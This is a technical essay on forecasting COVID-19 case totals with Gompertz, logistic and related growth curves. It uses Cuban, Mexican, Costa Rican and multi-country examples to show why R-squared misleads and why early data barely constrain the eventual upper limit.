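A forecaster should at least check that c is positive, that M is above the latest count and below the population, and that the curve doesn't stay above or below the data for weeks at a time. Many papers instead check how well the curve matches the data used to fit it. For example, *COVID-19 Forecasts for Cuba Using Logistic Regression and Gompertz Curves* reports good fit, low mean square errors and highly significant parameters, and concludes that its models are valid for forecasting the total number of cases in Cuba. R-squared also measures only this match, and for cumulative counts it is close to 1 almost regardless of how good the forecast is.

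Holding back data, as the Cuban study did, is a better test. Its authors write that they predicted the following twenty days with "very good precision". Starting each fitted rule from the first average and applying it day by day gives these forecasts:

| Middle day of the average | Smoothed count | Gompertz | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April (end of calibration) | 976 | 962 | 960 |
| 27 April | 1,432 | 1,466 | 1,403 |
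| 7 May (end of test) | 1,735 | 1,849 | 1,651 |

After ten days, both forecasts were within about 2% of the smoothed count. After twenty days, the Gompertz curve was 6.6% too high and the GLM 4.9% too low. These percentages look small partly because more than half of the 7 May count had already accumulated by the end of the calibration period. The smoothed count rose by 760 over the twenty days, and the errors of 114 and 85 cases were 15% and 11% of that rise.

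The test was also easier than it looks. The first six of the twenty test averages include days already used in the calibration. The fit was also no longer an early one, because the calibration data extended past each model's estimated peak in daily cases. That peak comes at a cumulative count of 900 on the fitted Gompertz curve and 788 on the fitted GLM, and the smoothed count had passed both values by 17 April.

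### The bootstrap

A forecaster can use a bootstrap to estimate how much M depends on chance variation in the data. For daily cases, the fitted curve gives an expected number of new cases for each day. The computer replaces each of these with a random number from a Poisson or similar distribution with that mean, which produces a simulated outbreak. It then fits the curve to the simulated data in the same way as to the real data and records the parameters. After many repetitions (Chowell and colleagues use 300 simulated series), the spread of the recorded values of M estimates its uncertainty. A 95% range runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these values.

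The Cuban study used 100,000 simulated series and added the noise to the cumulative counts. Each simulated count is the height of the fitted curve plus a Poisson number whose mean is the curve's new cases that day. Late in the calibration period, the Gompertz curve rises by about 50 cases a day, and a Poisson number with that mean is usually between 36 and 64. Because Poisson numbers are never negative, the simulated counts run about a day ahead of the curve on average. This has little effect on the fit, which uses pairs of successive counts and ignores their dates.

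The standard deviation of M was 167 cases for the Gompertz curve and 215 for the GLM. The study uses 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the fitted limit as a 95% range, which gives roughly 2,120 to 2,770 cases for Gompertz and 1,400 to 2,250 for the GLM. The ranges overlap only between 2,120 and 2,250, and each model's best estimate lies outside the other's range. At least one of the ranges must therefore be misleading about the eventual total. Ranges of this kind are generally too narrow because every simulated outbreak follows the fitted curve, with only random noise added.

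The study's charts understate the uncertainty even within one model. To draw the band around its Gompertz forecast, the program varies c with M held at its average, then varies M with c held at its average. It never combines a high M with a low c, although the two tend to occur together because a line that slopes down more gently takes longer to reach zero.

### Cuba's count after 10 May

The study appeared in 2022, but its comparison with data ends on 10 May 2020. The official bulletins report later counts, though their figures differ slightly from the study's printed series. For 8 May, the bulletin *Parte de cierre del día 8 de mayo* (2020) gives 1,754 cases, and the study gives 1,752.

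Cuba's confirmed case total passed the GLM's upper limit of 1,826 three days after the end of the printed data. On 13 May, 20 new cases brought the total to 1,830, according to OnCuba News' *This morning finds Cuba without deaths and with 20 cases of COVID-19* (2020). Chowell and Luo had warned that GLM forecasts made in the initial growth phase, before the inflection point, tend to be too low. The forecast for Cuba was too low even though the fitted curve was already past its peak.

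The Gompertz limit of 2,447 did far better. Guerrillero's *Cuba solo un nuevo caso positivo a la COVID-19* reported one new case on 18 July, which brought the total to 2,446. The next day there were no new cases for the first time in the epidemic, though 38 people were still ill, according to El Venezolano Houston's *Cuba reporta por primera vez cero casos de COVID-19 en un día*. Three new cases on 20 July took the total past the limit to 2,449, according to Guerrillero's *Coronavirus en Cuba parte de cierre del día 20 de julio*. The Gompertz limit was therefore within one case of the total on the day the first wave seemed to be over, three months after the last count used in the calibration.

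That result is impressive, but some of it was luck. Guerrillero's *Coronavirus en Cuba parte de cierre del día 25 de mayo* gives the official total for 25 May as 1,963. The fitted Gompertz curve gives 2,228 for that day, which is 13% too high. After that, the curve could add only about 220 cases before its limit, but Cuba reported another 483 by 18 July. The epidemic slowed sooner than the curve but then lasted longer, and the two errors happened to cancel out.

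The match also depends on when the first wave ended. González-Gross, Morgado-Vega and colleagues, in a study of asymptomatic infections in Havana, ended the first wave on 30 June. The health ministry's national total a day later was 2,353, about 4% below the Gompertz limit. Beldarraín Chaple (2021) describes the epidemic as under control in June and July and the rise in August as another outbreak. On either reading, the Gompertz limit is close to the size of the first wave, and the GLM limit is far too low, by about 620 cases if the wave ended in mid-July.

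Both limits failed within months as forecasts of Cuba's eventual case total. The ministry had counted 2,555 cases by 27 July and 3,866 by 27 August, the latter 58% above the Gompertz limit. On 20 April, a forecaster comparing the two fits would have had little reason to choose the right one for the first wave, because the curves were only two cases apart at the end of the calibration period.

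## What R-squared measures, and why it is nearly always close to 1

Papers that fit S-shaped curves to case counts usually report R-squared, and the value is usually above 0.99. The formula compares two sums of squares:

R-squared = 1 − Σ (C_i − C(t_i))² / Σ (C_i − C̄)²

The first sum adds up the squared gaps between the reported counts and the curve, and least squares makes this sum as small as possible. The second sum adds up the squared gaps between the counts and C̄, the mean of all the counts in the series, so it measures how widely the counts are spread. R-squared is 1 if the curve passes through every count, 0 if the curve fits no better than a horizontal line at the mean, and negative if it fits worse than that.

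For a straight line fitted by least squares, R-squared is also the share of the variance that the line explains. *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models* (Spiess and Neumeyer, 2010) points out that this does not hold for nonlinear curves, because the explained and unexplained parts of the variance no longer add up to the total. *R2 and nonlinear regression*, a help page from GraphPad, the maker of the statistics program Prism, says that Minitab, another such program, does not report R-squared for nonlinear fits, and that SAS labels it "Pseudo R2".

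### Two curves through the same five counts

Costa Rica's counts from 24 to 28 March 2020 are enough to calculate R-squared by hand. The first curve below is an exponential that grows at 0.128 per day and never levels off. The second is a logistic with an upper limit of 600. Both curves pass through the first and last counts, and neither is the best-fitting curve of its kind.

| Date | Count | Exponential | Squared gap | Logistic | Squared gap | Squared distance from the mean (233.4) |
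|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 177 | 177.0 | 0 | 177.0 | 0 | 3,180.96 |
| 25 March | 201 | 201.1 | 0.01 | 204.2 | 10.24 | 1,049.76 |
| 26 March | 231 | 228.5 | 6.25 | 233.3 | 5.29 | 5.76 |
| 27 March | 263 | 259.6 | 11.56 | 263.8 | 0.64 | 876.16 |
| 28 March | 295 | 295.0 | 0 | 295.0 | 0 | 3,794.56 |
| Sum | | | 17.82 | | 16.17 | 8,907.20 |

R-squared is 1 − 17.82/8,907.2 = 0.9980 for the exponential and 1 − 16.17/8,907.2 = 0.9982 for the logistic. Thirty days later, the exponential reaches about 13,600 cases and the logistic 599. Even a straight line through these counts has an R-squared of 0.997, although it is not a plausible model of an epidemic.

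The R-squared calculation uses only the five days in the table. The upper limit M affects R-squared only through the height of the curve on those days, so two curves that agree up to 28 March have the same R-squared even if they differ in April. Over the next four days Costa Rica reported totals of 314, 330, 347 and 375. Applying the same formula to those four counts, without refitting the curves, gives an R-squared of −10.8 for the exponential and −1.0 for the logistic.

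Curves with nearly equal R-squared also gave very different final totals in a published forecast for Mexico. *Modeling and prediction of COVID-19 in Mexico applying mathematical and computational models* (Torrealba-Rodriguez, Conde-Gutiérrez and Hernández-Javier, 2020) fitted Gompertz and logistic curves to the confirmed cases from 27 February to 8 May. R-squared was 0.9998 for the Gompertz curve and 0.9996 for the logistic. Their forecasts for 16 May, eight days ahead, differed modestly, at 47,576 and 42,131 cases, but their forecasts for the end of the epidemic were 469,917 and 59,470. An artificial neural network had the highest R-squared, 0.9999, and forecast a final total of 70,714. By 24 October Mexico had reported 874,171 cases.

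### Why cumulative counts score so high

R-squared compares the fitted curve with a horizontal line, which is a very weak baseline for a cumulative count. In the example above, the horizontal line puts Costa Rica at 233 cases on all five days. A cumulative count almost never falls, so nearly any curve that rises at a similar pace will be much closer to the data than this line.

The spread of the counts is also much larger than an error that would be visible on a chart. If a count rises steadily from zero, its standard deviation is about 29% of the final count. An R-squared of 0.99 then means the typical gap between the curve and the data is a tenth of that standard deviation, or about 3% of the final count. If the final count is a million cases, the typical gap is about 29,000.

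Using cumulative counts also pushes R-squared towards 1, because each count contains all the earlier ones, which smooths out the daily variation that a forecaster would like to understand. Between 24 March and 1 April, Costa Rica's daily count rose from 19 to 32, fell to 16 and rose again to 28. A model that ignores this variation and assumes the same number of new cases every day produces a straight line for the cumulative count. The best-fitting line, which adds about 25 cases a day, has an R-squared of 0.988. For the daily counts, the same model has an R-squared of about zero, because a constant cannot explain any of their variation.

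A fit to daily cases is therefore a harder test. Català and colleagues fitted Gompertz curves to case counts from Chinese regions where the first wave was over, and found R-squared values close to 1 for the cumulative counts and "relatively large" ones for daily new cases.

Economists have long known about this problem because many economic series also rise steadily. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) complained that published equations often combined a high R-squared with errors that were strongly correlated from one period to the next. In *Evaluating the regression model*, from OTexts' forecasting textbook, a straight-line formula predicts the number of air passengers in Australia from rice production in Guinea with an R-squared of 0.958, although the two are unrelated and simply both rose. According to the textbook, such a relationship may give reasonable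 short-term forecasts but will generally stop working later.

### Twenty-eight countries

Blanco, Stafford and colleagues (2021), in *A simple model for the total number of SARS-CoV-2 infections*, compared R-squared with forecast quality on a larger scale. They fitted four curves to the cumulative counts of 28 countries, using only the early part of each series, before its shape visibly changed. The four were a Gompertz curve, a quadratic (C = At² + Bt + D), a "simple square" without the middle term (C = At² + D) and an exponential.

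They also made forecasts as if the outbreak were still in progress. They fitted the curves to the first five days of each series, extended them to the last day of the early part, then added a day of data and repeated this. The 2020 preprint of the study, *Prospective Prediction of Future SARS-CoV-2 Infections Using Empirical Data*, counts how many days ahead each curve could forecast the final count to within a factor of two.

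| Curve | Parameters | Mean R-squared | Mean standard error of the fit (cases) | Mean days ahead within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | 3 | 0.998 | 1,699 | 28 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.992 | 5,613 | 36 |
| Simple square | 2 | 0.978 | 8,572 | 37 |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.957 | 11,257 | 15 |

The Gompertz curve had the best R-squared but ranked third at forecasting, while the simple square ranked third on R-squared and forecast the furthest ahead. That result depends on how forecasts are scored, though. In the 2021 paper, Blanco and colleagues scored forecasts by whether the actual count fell within the curve's 95% range. The simple square did poorly on this test, and the quadratic succeeded about half the time up to ten days ahead.

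The quadratic's R-squared is high partly because of how the researchers selected the data. They chose the end of each early period by eye and then confirmed the choice with the quadratic's R-squared, so they kept only data that a quadratic fits well. A quadratic also has no upper limit, so it cannot provide the M that a health ministry wants.

Blanco and colleagues call many of the Gompertz curve's upper limits unrealistic compared with national populations, and give China and India as examples, with limits of 0.014% and 0.33% of their populations. They consider these limits too low because they interpret the limit, M, as the threshold for herd immunity. But China's limit was too high. The curve fitted to four weeks of data beginning on 18 January gave a limit of 196,544 cases, more than twice the roughly 81,000 at which China's first wave levelled off. That fit had an R-squared of 0.993.

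For India, R-squared was 0.9997 and the fitted upper limit, M, was 4.52 million, 26 times the height of the curve on the last day of the fitted data. For Ireland, R-squared was 0.998 and M was 207,497, about 16 times the height on the last day. A limit that far above the data depends almost entirely on the equation. The software found no usable Gompertz fit for Brazil or Denmark, so the mean R-squared of 0.998 comes from the other 26 countries.

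The generalised logistic did even worse, as the software could not determine at least one of its parameters in each of the 28 countries. This study's equation has three shape exponents, more than the GL curve or the GLM, so it is especially hard to fit to a short series.

Portugal shows how much luck a single forecast can involve. Fitted to the first ten days of data, the exponential curve predicted 34 million cases by late April, in a country of 10.3 million people. The Gompertz curve predicted 18,953 and the quadratic 24,957. Portugal reported 23,683, so the Gompertz forecast was only 20% too low, which is very good for ten days of data. But the preprint's supplement also lists the lowest and highest forecasts for each country as the days went by. For Portugal, the Gompertz forecasts ranged from 0.74 to 1,747 times the actual count. The highest was about 41 million cases, worse than the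 exponential's 34 million.

| Country | Lowest Gompertz forecast ÷ actual count | Highest Gompertz forecast ÷ actual count |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.18 | 1.01 |
| Italy | 0.004 | 2.05 |
| Spain | 0.015 | 137 |
| Portugal | 0.74 | 1,747 |
| United States | 0.50 | 3.9 million |

Spain's highest forecast was more than 9,000 times its lowest, although both came from the same curve fitted to the same outbreak. These ranges would presumably have been even wider if the analysis had included the days on which the Gompertz fit was ambiguous. When the 2021 paper averaged the errors of forecasts up to 60 days ahead, the Gompertz curve generally predicted too few cases, so the extremely high forecasts were not typical.

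### A score of 0.9999 for a young epidemic

Villalobos Arias reported R-squared for several large countries in early April 2020.

| Country | Curve | Data up to | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | GL | 31 March | 0.998878 |
| China, two counts altered | GL | 31 March | 0.999885 |
| South Korea | GL | 31 March | 0.99875 |
| South Korea | GL with a rising line instead of M | 31 March | 0.99988 |
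| Italy | Gompertz | 30 March | 0.99968 |
| Spain | Gompertz | 31 March | 0.99941 |
| United States | Gompertz | 5 April | 0.999915 |

The United States has the highest R-squared, although its outbreak was still at an early stage. In the 28-country study, the early part of the US series runs from 2 March to the end of May, so 5 April is only about two fifths of the way through it. China had almost finished its first wave, yet its unaltered series had a lower R-squared than every other country in the table except South Korea. If R-squared measured how well a forecaster knows the upper limit, China would have scored higher than the United States.

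The US score is probably high because the outbreak was large. When a country reports tens of thousands of cases a day, chance variation is small relative to the total and the cumulative curve looks smooth. Costa Rica, with a few hundred cases, had values of about 0.9986.

R-squared for China rose from 0.9989 to 0.9999 because Villalobos Arias changed the data. The Chinese series jumps in mid-February, when Hubei changed how it reported cases. To remove the jump, Villalobos Arias set the count for 13 February equal to the previous day's and the count for 14 February equal to the next day's. This repair is defensible, but it raised R-squared without adding any information about where the epidemic was going.

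A plain logistic curve fitted to the Chinese data had an R-squared of 0.99955, which he called very good from a statistical point of view, but he still judged the curve unfit for prediction because many points were visibly off it. For South Korea, he described 0.99875 as "not very good". With values this close to 1, the difference between a good and a bad fit starts at the third or fourth decimal place.

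### AICc

Simulations by Spiess and Neumeyer confirm that small differences in R-squared matter, because clearly inferior curves changed it only in the third or fourth decimal place. They generated data from a known three-parameter S-shaped curve, at 26 points covering nearly the whole S, and added random noise of between 0.1% and 4% of the data's range. They made 2,000 data sets at each of six noise levels and fitted nine S-shaped curves to each data set. Even at the highest noise level, the average R-squared stayed above 0.99 for all nine curves.

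They compared R-squared with the corrected Akaike information criterion, AICc, which weighs the closeness of a fit against the number of parameters. For a least-squares fit with independent, normally distributed errors, and leaving out a constant, it is

AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here RSS is the sum of squared gaps, n is the number of data points and k is the number of parameters. Lower values are better. SAS's *Descriptions of Model Selection Criteria* calls the last term a correction for small sample sizes, and it grows quickly when there are few points per parameter.

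At low and medium noise, AICc picked the true curve in 82–83% of the data sets. Adjusted R-squared, which also penalises extra parameters, picked it in 43–48% and too often chose curves with four or five parameters. At the highest noise level, AICc's success rate fell to 49% and adjusted R-squared's to 35%. In one low-noise comparison, AICc favoured the true curve over a rival by 16 orders of magnitude, while the two curves' adjusted R-squared values were 0.9999787 and 0.9995823.

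AICc is much better than R-squared for choosing between curves that describe the same data, because it shows when an extra parameter isn't worth including. But it is calculated from the same past days as R-squared, and in the 28-country study the two mostly agreed. The Gompertz curve had the best AICc in 24 countries, including some where its upper limit was useless.

With very short series, AICc can also select the wrong curve. For Costa Rica's five counts, the two penalty terms add up to 10 for an exponential with two parameters and 30 for a logistic with three. To offset the difference of 20, the logistic would have to reduce the sum of squares by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and even the best logistic falls far short. AICc therefore selects the exponential, which gave the worse forecast within days. Some programs also count the size of the noise as a parameter, in which case the correction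 for the logistic has a zero in the denominator and AICc cannot be calculated.

### Residual plots

A residual is the value of a data point minus the value of the curve there. If the curve has the right shape, the residuals should be scattered randomly around zero, and OTexts recommends plotting them in several ways to check. R-squared does not depend on their order or their signs. The straight line through Costa Rica's nine counts has an R-squared of 0.988, but the first three counts are below the line, the next three above it and the last three below it. A plot of the residuals shows this pattern, which means that growth was slowing and a straight line is the wrong shape.

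Residual plots can also show a sudden jump, such as the one in China's counts in February, or a gap between the counts and the curve that widens as the count grows. If the gap widens, a forecaster may do better to fit the logarithms of the counts. Cumulative counts carry reporting errors forward, so some runs of residuals on one side of the curve are to be expected even when the curve has the right shape. Residuals from the daily counts are easier to interpret.

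A residual plot cannot show a bend that has not happened yet. Two curves can both leave small, patternless residuals even though their upper limits differ by a factor of eight.

### Errors on held-out days

Forecasters can only measure how well a curve forecasts by testing it on days it was not fitted to, as the Cuban study did. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* suggests holding back about 20% of the data for this test, and at least as many days as the longest forecast planned.

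Testing the two Costa Rica curves on the four days after 28 March, which were held back from the fit, shows a clear difference between them. For 1 April, the exponential curve predicts 492 cases and the logistic curve 415, against a reported 375. The errors are 31% and 11%, although the R-squared values differed by only 0.0002.

Villalobos Arias fitted Gompertz curves to South Korean data and checked them against later days. The largest error was 17.8% with 20 days of data and 6.5% with 25. *Prediction and Potential Spatially Explicit Spread of COVID-19*, a study of the Mexican state of Hidalgo, reports an R-squared of 0.997 for its Gompertz curve and an error of at most 4% over the twenty days after the fitted data. The forecast error is far more useful than the R-squared to a hospital planning for the next three weeks.

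Neither test provides much evidence about the upper limit, M. If the test period should be as long as the forecast, testing the upper limit requires data up to the end of the outbreak, when the forecast is no longer useful. A held-out error of 4% over twenty days is evidence about the next twenty days or so. Cuba's Gompertz curve and GLM were both within about 2% after ten days, even though their upper limits differed by a third.

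### What a low or falling value can show

R-squared is still useful for ranking curves fitted to the same series. The second sum in the formula depends only on the data, so the ranking is the same as ranking by the sum of squared gaps. The informative number is 1 − R-squared. In Mexico it was 0.0002 for the Gompertz curve and 0.0004 for the logistic, so the logistic's squared gaps added up to about twice as much. The Gompertz curve fitted better, and its predicted total was also closer to the actual one, though still far too low.

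A low R-squared is also more informative than a high one. Across the 28 countries, the exponential had the lowest mean R-squared, 0.957, and was the worst forecaster by a wide margin. The South Korean fit that Villalobos Arias found "not very good" missed the steady trickle of new cases at the end of the series. GraphPad recommends R-squared only as a reality check of this kind, for people who have repeated an experiment often enough to know which values to expect.

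Blanco and colleagues propose using a falling R-squared as a sign that a wave is beginning to subside. A forecaster fits a quadratic to the cumulative count and repeats the fit as new days arrive. R-squared stays high while the wave keeps growing along a quadratic, and Blanco and colleagues treat a drop below 0.985 as the signal. Any spreadsheet can do the calculation, and it doesn't require an estimate of M.

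The signal can be slow, however, because a quadratic can bend downwards and follow a slowdown for a while. A quadratic fitted to Costa Rica's nine counts from 24 March to 1 April has an R-squared of 0.996, well above the threshold, although daily cases fell from 32 to 16 within those nine days. A forecaster watching the daily counts would have noticed the drop much sooner.

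## Why early data barely determine the upper limit

A forecaster can solve a curve's rule for the growth rate g to find the upper limit M. On a Gompertz curve, g = c ln(M/C) gives

M = C exp(g/c)

The ratio g/c is how much ln C has left to rise. If g is 0.10 per day and c is 0.04 per day, the ratio is 2.5, and the count will eventually multiply by e^2.5, or about 12. Because M depends exponentially on this ratio, a small error in the ratio can cause a large error in M.

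| Decline rate c | M if g = 0.10 | M if g = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4C | 1.5C |
| 0.04 | 12.2C | 1.6C |
| 0.03 | 28C | 1.9C |

When g is 0.10, lowering c from 0.05 to 0.03 nearly quadruples M. When g is 0.02, the same change raises M by less than a third. A small percentage error in c causes a percentage error in M about g/c times as large. Daily cases peak when g = c, so the percentage error in M is larger than the error in c before the peak and smaller afterwards.

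Errors in the decline rate also have lopsided effects on the upper limit. Starting from c = 0.04 and g = 0.10, overestimating c by 25% lowers M by 39%, while underestimating it by 25% raises M by 130%. Early Gompertz limits can therefore be too high by a much larger factor than they are likely to be too low.

A forecaster would have trouble telling these outbreaks apart. Suppose the count today is 1,000 and g is 0.10, so that there are about 100 new cases a day. The Gompertz formula then gives the past and the future for each value of c:

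| c | Daily cases two weeks ago | Daily cases a week ago | Count in a week | Count in four weeks | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 27 | 61 | 1,805 | 4,512 | 7,389 |
| 0.04 | 27 | 59 | 1,841 | 5,389 | 12,182 |
| 0.03 | 27 | 57 | 1,880 | 6,648 | 28,032 |

The two curves give the same daily count for two weeks ago, to the nearest case. For a week ago they differ by four cases, but chance typically moves a daily count of 59 by about eight if cases occur independently. Their forecasts for next week are also within about 4% of each other. The curves differ much only in the distant future, and M is the total each one approaches in the long run.

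### The limit on a generalised logistic curve

The GL rule is g = αa(1 − (C/M)^(1/α)). Solving it for M gives

M = C(1 − g/(αa))^(−α)

For the plain logistic, α = 1 and the formula simplifies to M = aC/(a − g). The limit M is inversely proportional to a − g, the amount by which the growth rate has fallen since the start. Early in an epidemic, this difference is small because a and g are nearly equal.

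With a = 0.20, growth rates g of 0.17, 0.18 and 0.19 give upper limits M of 6.7C, 10C and 20C. Going from 0.18 to 0.19 doubles M, though it means only one extra new case a day for every hundred cases so far. At g = 0.20 there is no finite limit, and above that the formula gives a negative number. Late in the outbreak, M is much less sensitive to the growth rate, with 0.02 and 0.03 giving 1.1C and 1.2C.

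The forecaster also has to estimate a from the first weeks of the series, when the counts are smallest. If g is 0.18, an estimate of 0.20 for a gives an M of 10C, while 0.21 gives 7C and 0.19 gives 19C.

### Why the latest days matter most

Both formulas use today's count and today's growth rate, which can be estimated only from the last few days of data. Those days also contain much of the evidence that growth is slowing. On a logistic curve, the growth rate has fallen by aC/M since the start. This fall is proportional to C, so half of it has happened since the count was half its present size. With a = 0.20 and g = 0.18, that was less than four days ago, and late reports are still missing for the days since then.

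On a Gompertz curve the slowdown is spread more evenly, because g loses the same proportion every day. Three counts a week apart are enough to calculate M by hand. Let G₁ be the rise in ln C over the earlier week and G₂ the rise over the later one. Every week's rise is smaller than the previous one by the same ratio, G₂/G₁. Adding up all the future weekly rises as a geometric series gives

ln(M/C) = G₂² / (G₁ − G₂)

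Counts of 153, 446 and 1,000, for example, match the c = 0.04 curve to the nearest case. They give a G₁ of 1.070, a G₂ of 0.807 and an M of about 12,000. The denominator is only 0.262, so small changes in the counts change M a lot.

| Count two weeks ago | Count a week ago | Count today | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | 446 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 153 | 456 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| 153 | 436 | 1,000 | 23,900 |
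| 153 | 446 | 970 | 7,600 |
| 158 | 446 | 1,000 | 17,000 |

Moving ten cases from one week to the other can change the fitted upper limit M from 7,500 to 12,000, or from 12,000 to 23,900. A laboratory that sends in one batch a day late can shift that many cases. If 30 of today's thousand cases are still unreported, M falls by more than a third, because the missing cases make the latest growth look slower and the slowdown look steeper.

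Adding five cases to the oldest count, from two weeks ago, raises the fitted upper limit M to 17,000. But a small percentage error in today's count changes M nearly twice as much as the same percentage error in the oldest count, and today's count is the most likely to be incomplete.

A least-squares fit to all the days in between averages out some of the noise, but not errors that affect several days in the same direction, such as a weekend backlog or a new testing rule. When a few more days of data arrive, g changes, the estimate of c changes with it, and M can change by a factor of two or three, as it did in Costa Rica in March 2020.

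### M appears only in a slight bend

Taking logarithms of the logistic formula shows how far ln C departs from the straight line of exponential growth:

ln C = (ln M − b) + at + ln(1 − C/M)

The first two terms form a straight line with slope a. M appears in the bracket, but only together with b, which is also a free parameter. Multiplying M by ten and adding ln 10 to b leaves the line unchanged. We can therefore estimate M only from the last term, which bends the line downwards. When the count is 1% of M, this term makes it 1% lower than the straight line alone would give.

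The invented logistic outbreak with a limit of 10,000 had 180 cases on day 10 and 1,192 on day 20. A logistic curve with almost any other limit can pass through the same two counts, given suitable values of a and b. Between those two days, the curves differ most around the middle.

| Limit of the fitted curve | Count on day 15 |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 510 |
| 5,000 | 488 |
| 10,000 (true value) | 474 |
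| 20,000 | 468 |
| 100,000 | 464 |
| None (exponential) | 463 |

The true curve and an exponential with no limit are 11 cases apart on day 15. If the 1,012 new cases between day 10 and day 20 arrived independently, chance would typically move the day-15 count by about 14. A curve with a limit of 3,000 differs from the true curve by 36 cases, which is enough to be evidence against that limit, but one with a limit of 100,000 differs by only 10. Early counts can therefore rule out some low limits, but they barely constrain how high M might be.

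### An extra shape parameter can absorb the bend

So far the forecaster has known which equation the outbreak follows, which in practice nobody does.

Suppose a forecaster has somehow measured today's count, today's growth rate g and the proportional rate at which g is falling today, which we can call h. On a Gompertz curve h is always c. On a GL curve h is a(C/M)^(1/α), which is also a − g/α. Putting a = h + g/α into the formula for M gives

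M = C(1 + g/(αh))^α

As α grows, this approaches the Gompertz result, C exp(g/h). For the GLM, C' = rC^p(1 − C/M), the corresponding formula is

M = C(1 + 1/(h/g − 1 + p))

With g = 0.10 and h = 0.04, all the curves below have the same height today, the same slope and the same bend.

| Curve | M |
|---|---|
| GL, α = 0.5 | 2.4C |
| Logistic (GL with α = 1, GLM with p = 1) | 3.5C |
| GL, α = 2 | 5.1C |
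| GL, α = 10 | 9.3C |
| Gompertz | 12.2C |
| GLM, p = 0.9 | 4.3C |
| GLM, p = 0.7 | 11C |
| GLM, p = 0.6 | no limit |

In the last row, slower-than-exponential growth accounts for the whole slowdown, so no upper limit is needed. A 4% daily fall in g is consistent with an eventual total of three and a half times today's count, twelve times today's count, or no upper limit.

To choose between these rows, the forecaster would have to measure how h is changing, which is much harder than the already difficult task of measuring h. On a Gompertz curve h stays constant, and on a logistic curve it doubles whenever the count doubles. If both curves are at 1,000 cases today, the logistic curve was at 457 a week ago and the Gompertz curve was at 446, although the logistic limit is 3,500 and the Gompertz limit is 12,182. Two weeks ago they were further apart, at 187 and 153, but counts that small are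 unreliable.

Fixing the exponent in advance makes the estimates look better without solving the problem. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (Browning, Flegg and Murphy, 2025) demonstrates this with simulated cell cultures. Earlier work had shown that when all the parameters of a Richards curve are fitted freely, the exponent and the early growth rate depend strongly on each other, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Modellers commonly avoid this by assuming a plain logistic, which fixes the exponent. The study generated data from a Richards curve with α = 0.5, starting from several cell densities, and fitted a logistic to each series.

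The fits were excellent by an R-squared measure, and each gave a narrow range for the growth rate. But the estimated growth rate depended on the starting density, although the true rate was the same in every culture, so a biologist comparing the cultures would have reported a false difference. Browning and colleagues got more accurate estimates when they replaced the fixed formula for the slowdown with a smooth function estimated from the data.

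In cultures that had grown until they were full, the data showed the upper limit directly, so a wrong exponent distorted the growth rate. Case counts from early in an epidemic determine the growth rate fairly well but barely constrain the upper limit, M, so a wrong exponent distorts M instead.

### Recovery from perfect data

These difficulties all come from noise and from not knowing the equation. With the right equation and perfect data, M would be easy to find at any stage. Statisticians therefore distinguish structural from practical identifiability. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* defines a parameter as structurally identifiable if different values of it cannot produce identical model outputs. Practical identifiability is stricter. Simpson and Maclaren (2024) explain in *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models*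 that it requires a finite amount of imperfect, noisy data to be enough to identify the parameter, and that many structurally identifiable models do not meet this requirement.

Liyanage and colleagues proved that the Richards, GLM, generalised Richards and Gompertz models are all structurally identifiable from daily or weekly new cases, even if the starting count is unknown. Their method eliminates the variables that a forecaster cannot observe, leaving only the new cases, their derivatives and the parameters. The software normally cannot handle exponents that are not whole numbers, so they first rewrote the models with extra variables. A transmission model in the same study was identifiable only when they supplied the population size.

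The Gompertz case is short enough to follow by hand. Let y be the number of new cases per day and w the growth rate of y. Since y = gC, and g shrinks at the rate c while C grows at the rate g, we have w = g − c. As c is constant, w changes at the same rate as g, which is w' = −cg. Replacing g by w + c gives

c² + wc + w' = 0

Because w' is negative, this equation has exactly one positive solution. Suppose there are 100 new cases a day, their growth rate w is 0.06 per day, and w falls by 0.004 each day. Then c = 0.04 and g = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10. The cumulative count is 100/0.10 = 1,000, and M = 1,000 × e^2.5 = 12,182.

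The upper limit can be calculated from data at a single moment, however early, but the calculation requires w', the rate at which the growth of daily cases is itself changing. If g is 0.10, a w' of −0.005 gives a limit of 7,389, while a w' of −0.003 gives 28,032. Health ministries' daily counts are too noisy to distinguish these two values of w' over a few days.

### Recovery from noisy data

Liyanage and colleagues also tested practical identifiability. They fitted their models to weekly case counts from epidemics of mpox, COVID-19 and Ebola, and treated the fitted parameters as the true values. They then added random noise to the fitted curves to make 1,000 simulated series at each of four noise levels, and refitted the model to each series. Their Gompertz equation doesn't contain M, so the errors for that curve are in the initial growth rate r and the decline rate c.

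| Noise level | Mean error in M, Richards (mpox) | Mean error in M, GLM (Ebola) | Mean error in r, Gompertz (mpox) | Mean error in c, Gompertz (mpox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000004% | 0.00005% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 0.0003% | 0.002% | 0.26% | 0.27% |
| 10% | 0.0009% | 0.004% | 0.53% | 0.55% |
| 20% | 0.002% | 0.008% | 1.07% | 1.15% |

They concluded that all the models were practically identifiable from these data, but the series covered whole epidemics, so the result has little bearing on early forecasts. Once an outbreak has levelled off, M is roughly the last cumulative count, and almost any method will find it. In the fits to the real mpox data, for instance, the GLM and the Richards model both gave an M of 29,000, and the generalised Richards model gave 31,000.

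The noise also seems to have been far smaller than the percentages suggest. An error of 0.002% in a limit of 29,000 is about 0.6 cases. With 20% noise in the weekly counts, a week with 1,000 cases would typically be off by 200. Errors this small in the limit are consistent with noise of about 0.2 cases a week, which would result if the program used 0.2 as the standard deviation without multiplying it by the count.

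The definition of identifiability is also generous. A parameter counts as strongly identifiable if its mean error is no larger than the noise level, and as weakly identifiable if the error is up to ten times that level. At a noise level of 20%, M would still count as weakly identifiable if its estimates were wrong by 200% on average.

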